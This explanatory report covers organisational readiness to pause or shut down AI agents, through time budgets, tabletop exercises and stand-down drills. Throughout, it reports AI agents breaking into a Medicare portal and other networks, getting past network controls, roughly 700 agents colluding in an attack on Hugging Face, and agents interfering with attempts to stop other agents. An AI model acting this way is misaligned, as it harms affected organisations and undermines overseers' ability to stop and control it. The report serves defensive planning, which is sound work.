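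In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the Australian government. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), one of its agents, which had been researching medical spending, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learnt of this in August during a review of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company emailed the government at a publicly available address on 10 September (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)).

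The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to trace what happened next:

- 11 September: staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it was sent.
- 14 September: after a weekend, they begin checking whether the weakness is real.
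- 15 September: they confirm it, and take the portal offline at 6 p.m.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute hear about the breach.

The agency closed the portal about five and a half days after receiving the email. By then, OpenAI had gone at least 29 days without notifying the people affected by a documented incident. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts. OpenAI has since added alarms that go off during testing, and it told the New South Wales government about a later breach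 within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

The delay seems to have done little damage, because OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read patient records and the agency rated the impact as low. But Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach on its own. That is a good reason to measure notification by acknowledgement, since an unread email could meet an objective such as "we send a notice within 24 hours". The receiving organisation can test this inexpensively by sending a realistic report to its public inbox at three on a Saturday morning and seeing who reads it and when.

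Sometimes the order to stop comes from outside. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June after a US export-control directive, its staff had to cut off access, deal with customers who had lost a service and work out what would justify restoring it. They did not have to detect the danger or argue with an executive about it. Perez's account of the staged return suggests a useful exercise that begins with a government order and ends, days later in the scenario, with an argument over whether a new safeguard is good enough for a restart.

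### A time budget

Knowing how long each step takes helps only if the organisation also knows how much time it has before harm occurs. A time budget divides that period among noticing, reaching someone, deciding, acting and confirming. Time spent interpreting the warning counts as part of noticing or deciding. Informing outsiders and restarting usually fall outside the budget because they do not have to finish before harm occurs.

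At the night-shift engineer's company, for example, the agents issue the first mistaken refund at 2 a.m. The bank collects approved refunds at 2.45, and after that the company cannot get the money back, so the harm window is 45 minutes. As the engineer understands company policy, a director has to approve any pause.

| Step | Director must approve (minutes) | Engineer may pause first (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
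| Noticing | 12 | 12 |
| Reaching someone | 9 | 0 |
| Deciding | 22 | 3 |
| Acting | 4 | 4 |
| Confirming | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **55** | **27** |

With the director's approval, the engineer paused the agents at 2.47 and confirmed the pause at 2.55, but the money had already left at 2.45. Nobody was especially slow. The director, who had been asleep, reasonably wanted to know whether the refunds were part of a promotion, and the engineer needed time to find out.

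Better equipment would not help much. A control that paused the agents in one minute instead of four would bring the total to 52 minutes. An alert that reached the engineer as soon as the first refund went out would bring it to 43, which is inside the window by only two minutes. The total falls most if the on-call engineer can pause the agents first and the director reviews the decision afterwards. The engineer then needs three minutes to decide and does not have to reach anyone. The director can still take 22 minutes to think it over while the agents are paused.

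The time should include confirmation because the check is how the engineer finds out if the pause has failed, even though a pause that works prevents the harm whether or not anyone checks. At 27 minutes she has 18 left. Repeating the pause and the check would take another 12, so she has time for a second attempt. The director's version does not leave enough time for one.

Planners should take the figures in a budget from exercises and real incidents, and look at the slow results as well as the typical ones. Eurasia Review's defence piece warns that an average response time can hide occasional delays that run past a critical deadline. If the director usually answers in nine minutes but is unreachable one night in ten, the average is of little use on that night. Delays at different steps are often linked, because a holiday weekend can slow down the engineer, the director and the director's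 deputy all at once. Adding up the slowest result for every step may therefore be realistic, though it would be too pessimistic if the delays were independent.

### The price of pausing first

Letting an engineer pause first means more unnecessary stops. She will halt some agents that were doing what the company wanted, because she has three minutes, whereas the director would have used some of the 22 minutes to find out about the promotion.

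A rough calculation shows when this is worth it. Let *p* be the chance that an alarming alert is real, *L* the loss that an immediate pause would prevent, and *C* the cost of an unnecessary pause. Pausing first pays if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose that one alert in ten is real and that an unnecessary pause costs the company £2,000 in delayed refunds and staff time. Pausing first would save money on average if a real incident would otherwise cost more than £18,000. If the company gets twenty such alerts a year, it should expect about eighteen unnecessary pauses and two useful ones.

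The calculation favours pausing an agent that moves money, provided that the pause causes little disruption and payments can resume afterwards. It may favour keeping a hospital system running, though the hospital could still let its on-call staff remove the system's riskiest permissions. In either case, the authority to act early should be limited to pausing, because a shutdown can take much longer to reverse and a restart is seldom needed within minutes.

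The formula also omits the effect of managers' reactions. If they grumble at each of the eighteen unnecessary pauses, the engineer will learn to hesitate before the nineteenth. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the pause was reasonable given what she knew at the time. If managers think eighteen is too many, they should improve the alerts.

Authority to pause first also has limits. Lee, the SANS writer, recommends a post-mortem on the Hugging Face attack that covers shutdown authority granted in advance, and he discloses that he co-wrote it. The idea is sensible, but it is unclear whether it would have changed the outcome on 27 June. OpenAI's on-call staff looked at the evidence and advised against a stop, and they did not say that they were waiting for permission. An organisation with that problem needs practice in interpreting warnings, and perhaps a rule that certain behaviours,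 such as agents probing a network outside their task, trigger a pause unless somebody can justify continuing.

### When the system is faster than people

One objection to these tests is that AI acts too fast for people to intervene. An agent with the right credential could delete a company's database in a few seconds, and a budget of 27 minutes would not prevent that. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from roughly four and a half days, an average of nearly three a minute. On 11 July the agents received confidential data three minutes after planting a malicious file on its platform.

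The objection is correct for single actions but weaker for whole incidents. The attack on Hugging Face went on for days after those three minutes, and OpenAI's first warnings came more than six weeks before the attack. AISI's agent was active for up to three days. In both cases, a person who understood what was happening could have prevented a great deal of harm without having to act quickly.

When harm can arrive in seconds, people have to set limits beforehand, as with Bainbridge's fastest plant failures. They can require a second approval for any deletion, cap refunds per hour, or have the system suspend an agent automatically if its monitor stops working. After an automatic stop, people usually have hours or days to decide whether the system may run again. An exercise for such a system would check that the limit trips, that staff can restore lost data from a copy the agent could not reach,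 and that an authority holder can resist pressure to restart too soon. It would leave out testing how quickly staff can press the pause button.

Accepting this reply means accepting that nobody exercises judgement in the seconds that matter, and that the limits protect only against the kinds of harm somebody anticipated. Limits also go out of date. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Agents may also get round a limit. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent from reaching the internet, and the agent then found a way past them.

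Moving the human decision to the restart does not make it easy either. OpenAI's staff had about two days between taking the compromised server offline and resuming the evaluations, and they did not have to act faster than an agent. They had enough time, but they had not yet understood what the agents were doing.

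## Tabletop exercises for the people who decide

OpenAI's staff had to judge in those two days whether a repaired system was safe to run again. People can practise that judgement by talking it through in a tabletop exercise. The format suits decisions for which people have minutes or hours but lack facts.

### Choosing the decision and the people

Organisers should begin with one decision that they doubt the organisation can make well. Hurley reports that Howard Foard, who directs wargames and exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, asks clients why they want a tabletop exercise and likes them to name a weakness, such as a poor plan for communicating in a crisis. An AI developer might answer that nobody knows who would pause a training run if the chief executive objected. "We want to be ready for AI incidents" is too broad an answer, because participants would spend a few minutes on each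 of detection, law, the press and recovery, and probably decide nothing.

The organisers then write objectives, which need to differ for executives and engineers. In Foard's examples, a technical team practises its written procedures and notes where it improvises, while executives practise deciding whether to pay a ransom. Hurley also cites a white paper by CYGNVS, which sells an incident-response platform, that advises setting the criteria for success beforehand. This is sound advice, because observers who set the criteria afterwards will be tempted to match them to whatever their colleagues managed.

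An authority holder should be able to meet her exercise objective by deciding not to stop the system, as long as she gives a reason in time. If participants know they can pass only by stopping the system, they will stop it every time, and the organisers will learn nothing about their judgement.

The people who would actually make the decision have to take part, along with their deputies. If a decision-maker and her deputy are in the same room, the deputy will probably defer to her, so the facilitator can send her out halfway through or run the exercise twice, with each of them in charge once. Someone with no say in the decision should also be there to explain what a pause would do to the system. At a company that rents its model, that person may have to come from the supplier. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop discussed how suppliers may control the technical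 records and the means of repair that a customer needs in an incident. If the supplier won't attend, the organisers can at least check what the contract requires it to provide.

The chief executive should take part if the decision would reach her, as a decision to stop a costly training run would. But staff may then wait for her opinion before giving theirs, and an engineer who thinks the run should stop may keep quiet. One remedy is to hold two sessions, the first with the facilitator playing her part and the second with her in the room. In the second session, the facilitator can ask the most junior person to speak first. A board rarely has to decide anything within hours, so the facilitator can usually speak for it too. A director should attend if the scenario may end with someone asking the board to overrule the chief executive.

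Outside observers, such as auditors or a regulator's staff, notice habits that colleagues have stopped noticing. However, participants may try to impress them, and the company's lawyers may worry about what they write down. An organisation holding its first tabletop exercise will probably learn more without outsiders, because people will more readily admit that they don't know the rules. Once the organisation has fixed the obvious faults, an outsider's opinion is worth having even if people speak less openly.

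### Writing the scenario and running it

An inject is news or a complication that the facilitator introduces during an exercise. Each inject should change what a sensible person would decide or make the decision harder to carry out. Foard wants scenarios to be realistic ("We're not writing a movie script"). In one inject used by Betsy Soehren Jones, a consultant who runs exercises for energy companies, the chief information officer is stuck in a lift. She also sometimes combines a natural disaster with a cyberattack. She told Hurley that this is realistic because a utility is weakest during a storm, so a hostile state would attack then. For an AI company, the comparable moment may be the week of a product launch.

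Foard also warns that the systems people use to coordinate their response may be unavailable during an AI-assisted attack. An inject could take away the company's chat service and have participants work out how they would reach one another.

Organisers have to plan for different decisions by the participants. If participants pause the system at the first sign of trouble, a later scripted update about the damage it is still doing will make no sense. Organisers also need to keep participants from arguing about the premises. The American research organisation RAND sets its AI exercises 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that the world has otherwise changed little. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which takes two hours and requires no preparation from players.

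Participants should usually know the date but not the scenario. Senior people have full diaries, so a surprise exercise mostly tests who is free. Surprise is more useful for a single phone call, such as ringing the deputy on a Sunday night to see whether she answers.

Organisers must also make sure nobody mistakes the invented news for real news. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario went beyond the headquarters of the North American air-defence command by mistake, and American aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. Every inject should therefore carry the word "exercise". Unannounced exercises need the most care, because recipients have no reason to suspect that a message is invented.

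The exercise label can also get lost when AI systems process a message. The same article describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third proposes an urgent response. A company whose agents read staff email could avoid this risk by handing out injects on paper.

Someone other than the facilitator should observe, because a person steering the discussion may not notice that the finance director has been silent for twenty minutes. In RAND's exercises, the facilitator plays the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting, while separate note-takers record what players say and what information they seem to need. Girven, a RAND researcher, counts "moments of hesitation" among the data. For a company, this means recording what people decided, when they decided it, and when they asked for something.

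The debrief should start as soon as play ends. At the end of RAND's second turn, the facilitator asks players to reassess their first decisions, and in some sessions they also consider what could have prevented the crisis. If the organisers wait until the next day, participants will have talked it over and may have settled on an account that is more flattering than the notes.

### What participants found in past exercises

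Smith and colleagues ran RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario four times in 2025. Players act as senior US officials advising the president after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which are now spreading through systems worldwide.

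In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted the government could. They did not know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could switch off the riskiest and leave the rest running. A shutdown would also need the cooperation of the companies that built and sold the machines, some of them abroad. Some players suggested off switches would have to be physically built in. They wanted a detailed plan before any crisis, and thought the United States had not done the work to produce one.

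These doubts are the players' opinions, and RAND did not test whether a shutdown was possible. The 50 participants were officials and policy analysts. Smith and colleagues do not mention anyone who runs a power grid or a fleet of robots, who might have answered some of the questions quickly. But the doubts did not depend much on who was playing. They came up both in the first run, where 12 of the 14 players were analysts, and in the fourth, where all 11 were current or former officials. A company can avoid part of this problem by having an engineer list, before the exercise, which systems it can stop separately and what else would stop with each one.

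Players' choices also depended heavily on who they thought had attacked. They believed that an attack by China would call for military preparations, while a rogue AI agent would call for rapid cooperation with China, and they saw little chance of doing both. They identified some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a different scenario, in which China exploits unrest over AI, describes a similar difficulty. In seven games between June 2025 and April 2026, players struggled to identify the source of the campaign and choose a response quickly enough to be useful. An authority holder can prepare by listing the steps she would take whatever the cause, which for most agents would include a pause.

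The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held an exercise in Washington on 8 April 2025 that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. Participants played US agencies and foreign governments. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that one of them, Peter Huang, said no plan or manual existed for any of these events and that a comprehensive one seemed impossible to write. He was only one participant, but his second point is a good reason not to follow every exercise with a longer manual.

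CISA did use its exercises to write a manual, but on a narrower subject. The first exercise took place on 13 June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, participants spent four hours working through a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* lists aims including assessing participants' response procedures and finding ways to share information. One official, Clayton Romans, told CyberScoop that part of the purpose was to agree on a vocabulary with companies that were new to the field.

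CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records that a second exercise tested a draft of the resulting playbook. The agency published the final version in January 2025. CISA says that about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, and that the playbook guides companies on sharing information voluntarily and explains what the agency may do with that information. Testing the results of one exercise in a second is a good model for companies. The playbook would help the night-shift engineer's employer after an incident, but the company would still have to decide who may pause its agents.

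In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, has a 60-minute role-play with no attacker. A data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while people are relying on it to judge a video that could have grave geopolitical consequences. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, also describes an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, which found that 95% did not involve an attacker. The data predate today's agents, and the press may have missed some attacks, but the finding is a good reason to hold some exercises about ordinary faults.

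Brennen does not report how participants in the role-play performed, but her advice on planning is more useful to organisers. She says it can take weeks to work out why an AI system went wrong, so each system needs a short-term containment plan for what to do with it in the meantime. She also wants an incident policy to specify who decides, and to give guidance on when to keep watching a misbehaving system and when to stop it. A one-hour tabletop exercise would be enough to find out whether executives agree on who decides and on when to stop a system.

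Other recent exercises had little to do with stopping an AI system:

- In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full day on possible futures for AI and security, which led to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.
- On 27 April 2026, the US Army asked 14 security executives how existing AI tools could help defend its networks. The head of Army Cyber Command took away 19 points to consider, according to the Army's account in EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*.
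- Members of two US House committees and their staff worked through a Taiwan crisis with AI-driven attacks on ports and railways, as SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* reports.
- Ten RAND exercises, with 119 participants, dealt with an AI-generated virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*).

A half-day workshop in April 2026 came closer. It was held at the conference of the IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance. Small teams had to manage an AI system that had "gone rogue", according to the programme for IAPP's *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). A manager could learn a good deal from such a workshop, but not whether the deputy at her own company can be reached by phone.

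Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank told a parliamentary committee it was using scenario analysis and simulations to test the risks of AI to the financial system. The Bank's *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes a large-scale exercise, held with the financial industry, on an infrastructure failure that required a total shutdown and restart. That exercise was not about AI, but a scenario in which many banks had to stop the same trading agent and restart it safely could use parts of its design.

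OpenAI's preparedness exercises may also be tabletop exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that a spokesperson said teams "discuss and work through" scenarios.

### A 90-minute exercise on pausing a training run

In an invented scenario, an AI developer is 40 days into a 60-day training run. The model learns by attempting tasks in sealed test environments, and a second model, the monitor, reads the records and flags suspicious attempts. The company rents its computers for £400,000 a day whether or not it uses them, so a six-hour pause would waste £100,000. The pause would lose at most an hour's work, because engineers save the state of the run every hour.

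The head of research is the authority holder and the head of safety is her deputy. Under company policy, either may pause the run for up to a day, and a longer pause needs the chief executive's approval. The deputy may approve a restart if the head of research is away. All three take part, with the finance director, a lawyer and the engineer who operates the run. One observer records times and another records reasons.

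The exercise tests whether this group can decide to pause the run, or decide not to, on incomplete evidence. It has three objectives:

- The authority holder or her deputy makes a first decision within 15 minutes of the first inject.
- The deputy takes charge within five minutes of learning that the head of research is unreachable.
- Before play ends, the group says what would have to be true for the run to restart.

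The facilitator spends the first ten minutes on the background and the rules. Play then lasts an hour, and the debrief takes the final twenty minutes.

| Minute | Inject | A good response | A poor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The monitor has flagged 0.6% of attempts since midnight, up from 0.2%. An engineer has read 20 of them: 3 look like deliberate attempts to reach the internet, 11 look like ordinary mistakes and 6 are unclear. The monitor had an update yesterday. | The group asks for the old monitor to read the same records, and sets a time at which it will pause the run if it has no answer | The group asks for more analysis and sets no deadline |
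| 22 | The head of research is on a five-hour flight with no connection. She leaves the room. | The deputy says that she is in charge and makes the next decision herself | People draft a message for the head of research to read when she lands |
| 34 | A customer will cancel a £30 million contract if the model is late. The schedule has four spare days. | The finance director works out what a short pause would cost, and the deputy takes that into account | The group treats the whole £30 million as the cost of a pause |
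| 46 | A university says that a computer at the company has been scanning its network since 3 a.m. | The deputy pauses the run if it is still going, asks for independent confirmation and has somebody reply to the university | The group argues about what the model intended, and the lawyer holds back any reply until the cause is known |
| 58 | Engineers have found a gap in the network controls and closed it. The chief executive wants to restart tonight. | The deputy names a test that the repaired system must pass and the person who will judge it | The deputy agrees because there is a repair, or refuses without saying what would change her mind |

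At minute 10, a pause and a short delay are both defensible. Suppose the group puts the chance of a real problem at 5%. By the formula for pausing first, a six-hour pause costing £100,000 is worthwhile if a real problem would cost more than £1.9 million. Most executives would probably expect a model that breaks into other people's networks to cost more than that, so the group needs a good reason to continue. One such reason might be that it can get the old monitor's result in ten minutes.

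The second inject is awkward because the chief executive is still in the room. Everyone may look at her, and she may start giving orders, although company policy puts the deputy in charge. The observers should write down who speaks first. If the chief executive takes over, the company has learned that its written policy doesn't match how it makes decisions, and it should change either the policy or the practice.

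A six-hour pause would use up only one-sixteenth of the spare time, so the contract is not yet at risk. The inject tests whether anyone works this out before becoming alarmed by the number. Refusing to discuss money would also be a mistake, because a week's pause could lose the contract, and the chief executive would have to weigh that before approving the pause. A harder version of the exercise could leave no spare days.

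The facilitator needs two versions of the fourth inject. If the run is still going, the scanning continues. If the group has already paused the run, the university says the scanning stopped at about the time of the pause, which is some evidence that the pause worked. For the fifth inject, OpenAI's failed restart in July shows why the test before restarting should look for other routes.

Organisers should sometimes replace the fourth inject with one that shows the model is not at fault. For example, participants could learn that the old monitor flags only 0.2% of the same records, so yesterday's update explains the rise. In RAND's exercises the situation usually gets worse in the second turn, and people who have attended a few such exercises will expect that. Without an occasional false alarm, they may pause at minute 10 because they expect things to get worse, regardless of the evidence.

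Before anyone speaks in the debrief, the facilitator asks everyone to write down who they thought was in charge at minute 25. If six people give three different names, the most urgent repair is to make clear who is in charge. The facilitator then asks the deputy what she would have needed to hear to decide sooner, and the engineer whether he kept any doubts to himself.

### What a discussion cannot show

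A tabletop exercise is a discussion, so it will not reveal a broken control, such as the night-shift engineer's expired credential. When the deputy in this exercise orders a pause, the engineer says "done" and the facilitator moves on. In a real pause, the order might not reach every computer, or the scheduling software might restart the work automatically. Tom's Hardware mentions a start-up whose kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent.

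British regulators require the largest banks to withstand simulated attacks on their live systems, while American regulators encourage tabletop exercises, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. The 2025 results of the British tests showed that important institutions still struggled with basic security. The tests concern hackers rather than the control of AI, but in both cases a written policy can look sound until somebody tries the equipment.

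A tabletop exercise is also a poor guide to what people do under stress. The deputy who calmly spends an imaginary £100,000 may hesitate when the money is real, she has been awake since four and the chief executive is angry. The exercise is also easier because the facilitator tells her that something has happened, whereas nobody had told OpenAI's on-call staff in June that the scanning alert was important.

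Organisers can narrow the gap a little by asking people to do the small things they say they would do. If the deputy says she would ring the cloud provider, the facilitator can hand her a phone and warn the provider that the call is part of an exercise. If she says the policy allows her to pause the run, the facilitator can ask her to find the page. The number may be wrong, or the page may say something else. This may still be easier than acting in a real incident, because she is doing it during the day, surrounded by colleagues who expect her to do it.

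A bad result in a tabletop exercise therefore deserves more weight than a good one. If a group cannot agree in a calm discussion on who is in charge, it is unlikely to agree during an emergency. If the group does well, the company knows that its plan makes sense and that these people understand it, but still has to find out whether they can carry it out.

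## Live drills that stop a running AI system

Having people stop a running AI system is the most reliable way to find out whether they can. For agents, the main live drill is the stand-down drill. It has to check that the agent's access has ended and that its activity has stopped, because either can happen without the other. An agent may be idle while its password still works, or it may lose its password just after sending a payment instruction that another system will carry out an hour later.

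Homeland Security News Wire, which recommends the drill, describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The harness determines what the agent can do, so a model's reply that it has stopped is weak evidence if it can still use its tools. The article advises organisations to give agents no access to their systems until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. Taken literally, this is impossible, because a drill cannot test whether an agent gives up access it never had. Organisations could instead start by giving agents access only to unimportant systems.

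In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill of this kind for network operators. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a notice to a supplier and a queued account update. Halfway through, the operator withdraws the agent's permission. Staff then check whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials stopped working, any delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. Tsipursky, a consultant, does not report having tried the drill, but stopping the agent halfway is a good idea because stopping an idle agent would not show whether the procedure can halt work in progress.

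### Choosing the system, the time and the limits

The system that could do the most damage probably needs a drill most, but it may be a bad one to start with. Saul (2025), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, warns that killing an agent can corrupt data that other systems rely on, and that returning a model to an earlier version can break services built on the current one. Saul runs the team at Amazon's cloud business that helps customers with security incidents. He says customers improvise these measures during an incident and can do more damage than the attacker. His slides give no figures for how often this happens.

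Saul's remedy is to list, for each part of an AI system, the ways to contain it, the harm each would do to the business and who has the authority to accept that harm. The options include revoking access, isolating the part and switching to a fallback. Engineers and the managers whose work depends on the system should check the list together. Drill organisers need the same information because they will be causing some of that harm on purpose. If nobody knows what a stop would break, the organisation should find out by stopping a test copy.

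A quiet weekday morning is better for a first drill than a more realistic time, such as 3 a.m. on a Sunday, because the people who can repair a mistake are at work. Organisers should avoid launches, the end of the financial quarter and any day when engineers are already changing the system. Once the procedure works in the morning, they can try it at night.

They then write down which agents the drill may stop, for how long, and what would make them end it early. At the night-shift engineer's company, they might limit the drill to two hours and to the agents that handle refunds below £20, and end it early if more than 60 customers are waiting.

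Everyone also needs an abort word that ends the exercise at once. An unrelated word such as "harbour" is clearer than "stop", which the engineer may think is part of the scenario. The organisers must decide in advance what happens to the agents when somebody says it. Restarting them at once would make sense if customers are suffering and the logs look normal. If an agent is doing something nobody can explain, the drill has become an incident and the agents should stay off.

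### Giving the order and carrying it out

The order to stop the system should travel the way it would in an emergency. The organisers send a test alert to the usual place and wait. The person on duty interprets it and reaches someone with the authority to order the stop, or acts on her own authority if the policy allows it. If an organiser simply told her to press the button, the drill would test only the button. She must use her own account, because if she borrowed an administrator's login, nobody would notice that her own credentials had expired.

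Organisers also have to define what counts as a stop, because ending the agent's own process may not be enough. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* summarises August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, says that killing a process does not help much if the access tokens it used remain valid.

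When a company rents its agents, the supplier can stop the model but may be unable to revoke every permission. TechRadar notes that, under the American practices of October 2026, an AI developer should revoke the credentials it controls. The customer must revoke any permissions it granted in its own email or payment system. A drill for a rented agent therefore needs to involve both companies, or at least test the customer's ability to revoke those permissions.

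In a hypothetical drill, a company runs nine agents on a test copy of its system. One coordinator takes refund requests from a queue and hands them to eight workers. The organisers load 200 made-up requests and send an alert at 10.10. The night-shift engineer opens it at 10.13 and decides to pause the agents at 10.16. At 10.20, her console shows that all nine have paused.

### Why a confirmation on the screen is not proof

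The payment system's log shows three more refunds approved at 10.23, although the agents had paused. Three of the workers had already sent approvals to the payment system, which processes them in batches, and nobody had instructed it to discard them. Of the 200 requests, the system paid 92 before the pause and three after it, and 105 never went through.

The console showed the agents' status correctly but had no information about the payments. In a similar hypothetical example from Gulf News, the business would need to find out whether each payment was pending, complete or still possible to stop. The fix in this drill is to add a step that holds all approvals from the agents, since a faster pause button would not have affected the three refunds.

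A console can also show the wrong status for the agents, for instance if it reports that it sent the stop order but not whether the agents stopped. A second person should therefore check records that the agents cannot alter and that the console did not produce.

| What may be continuing | Where to look | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is still working | The log of the service that runs the model | No request from any listed agent after the stop |
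| An agent still has access | The system that issues credentials | Every credential fails when a tester tries it |
| Delegated tasks are running | The task scheduler | Every task that the agents started has ended |
| Earlier instructions are taking effect | The system that receives them, such as payments | No new action after the stop |
| The agents have left something behind | Lists of accounts and scheduled jobs from before and after | Staff can explain every addition |

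An empty log may only mean that logging has failed. The checker can rule this out by doing something harmless after the stop, such as approving one test refund by hand, and making sure that it appears in the log. If the payment system runs a batch every hour, she also has to watch long enough to cover the next batch.

Credentials that expire by themselves can mislead the checker too. Tsipursky suggests giving an agent access that lasts only for a set maintenance period, and testing whether staff can withdraw it before the period ends. The checker has to try the credential before it expires, because one that expires at 11.00 will fail at 11.05 whether or not anyone revoked it.

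The check may show that everything stopped, that something continued, or that the records are too incomplete to tell. Eurasia Review's defence piece calls the last case unverified control and warns that organisations easily mishandle it, because they carry on when they cannot prove that anything dangerous is happening. An organisation that gets this result in a drill should fix its record-keeping before it repeats the drill.

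How long the organisation keeps the records also matters. TechRadar reports that OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days. The drill is a convenient time to ask an analyst to retrieve a record from four months ago.

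Staff who built the stop procedure have some reason to hope that it worked, so it may be worth paying an outside checker. Tsipursky recommends one, particularly where a supplier reports that everything is healthy. California may eventually expect something similar of the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 that asks for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models, with continuing independent checks that the shutoffs work, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*.

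### Stopping agents that work together

Homeland Security News Wire argues that a stand-down drill should involve agents working as a team. It cites findings by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, about July's attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Nobody would have predicted this from testing a single agent.

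Teams of agents can be hard to stop even when every agent behaves as its designers intended. Suppose the engineer can pause only one agent at a time, and each pause takes 25 seconds. Pausing nine agents takes her nearly four minutes. If she starts with the workers, the coordinator will reassign their unfinished tasks to the workers still running. If she starts with the coordinator, the workers will finish the tasks they already have. She needs a single control that stops all nine.

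Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that organisations should list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent's work its own identity, so that staff can revoke its access with controls they already have. Stopping a group that is too small may leave a collaborating agent running, while stopping a large one interrupts many agents that were doing useful work. Agents that share a queue, a credential or a place to leave messages for one another naturally belong in the same group.

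A drill can test the boundary by stopping one group and watching the others. If a second group slows down or starts reporting errors, it depends on the first and the list is wrong. Staff should also compare the list with the agents that appear in the logs, which could reveal a leftover like the model OpenAI missed in July.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents may interfere when people try to stop another agent. Financial Express reports a September 2026 study of 17 models in which this happened in 38.3% of test runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The settings were artificial, and the result may not carry over to ordinary use. It is another reason to put the stop in the systems that grant access, where it does not depend on the agents' cooperation.

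### Running the work without the AI

Staff should do the essential work themselves for a while with the agents off. Eurasia Review's defence piece recommends this so that an organisation never becomes too dependent on an AI system to switch it off. A person with the authority to stop the system will look for reasons to wait if she believes that stopping it will halt the business, and she may be wrong about that.

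Suppose the refund agents handle 600 requests a day, or 25 an hour. In the drill, three clerks process eight an hour each, or 24 in total, and almost keep up. At night the company has only one clerk, so the backlog would grow by 17 an hour and reach 136 by the end of an eight-hour shift. For refunds, a backlog of that size is a nuisance, but the company can clear it the next day. After the drill, the engineer can pause the agents at 2 a.m. knowing roughly how large the backlog will get.

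The same practice helps when somebody else turns the system off. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that suddenly losing a model could disrupt a business overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security added that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. A company whose fallback is another model from the same supplier should include losing both in its drill.

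Manual work also shows what the staff have forgotten. If only one clerk remembers how to approve a refund by hand, that is a weakness no test of the agents could have revealed. The clerks could also practise finding and reversing a few errors made up for the drill, since Gulf News points out that halting further changes to customer records does not correct those an agent has already made.

### A test copy or the real system

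An organisation can hold the drill in a test copy or in production, meaning the system that customers and staff actually use.

| | Test copy | Production |
|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Whether the procedure works on the parts that staff copied, and whether people can use the controls | Whether it works with real credentials, real volumes of work and forgotten connections |
| What it can miss | Agents, accounts and connections that nobody knew to copy | Responses to behaviour too dangerous to allow on a real system |
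| Main risk | False confidence | Corrupted work and delays for customers |
| Main cost | Building the copy and keeping it up to date | Staff on standby and a disrupted service |

Staff can stop a test copy twenty times in a day, at a different point in its work each time. This repetition is useful because agents may behave differently from one run of a task to the next. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives this unpredictability as one reason why incidents with agents call for more than established security practice. Staff can also let a test agent attempt something that would be alarming in production, such as approving a £1 million refund.

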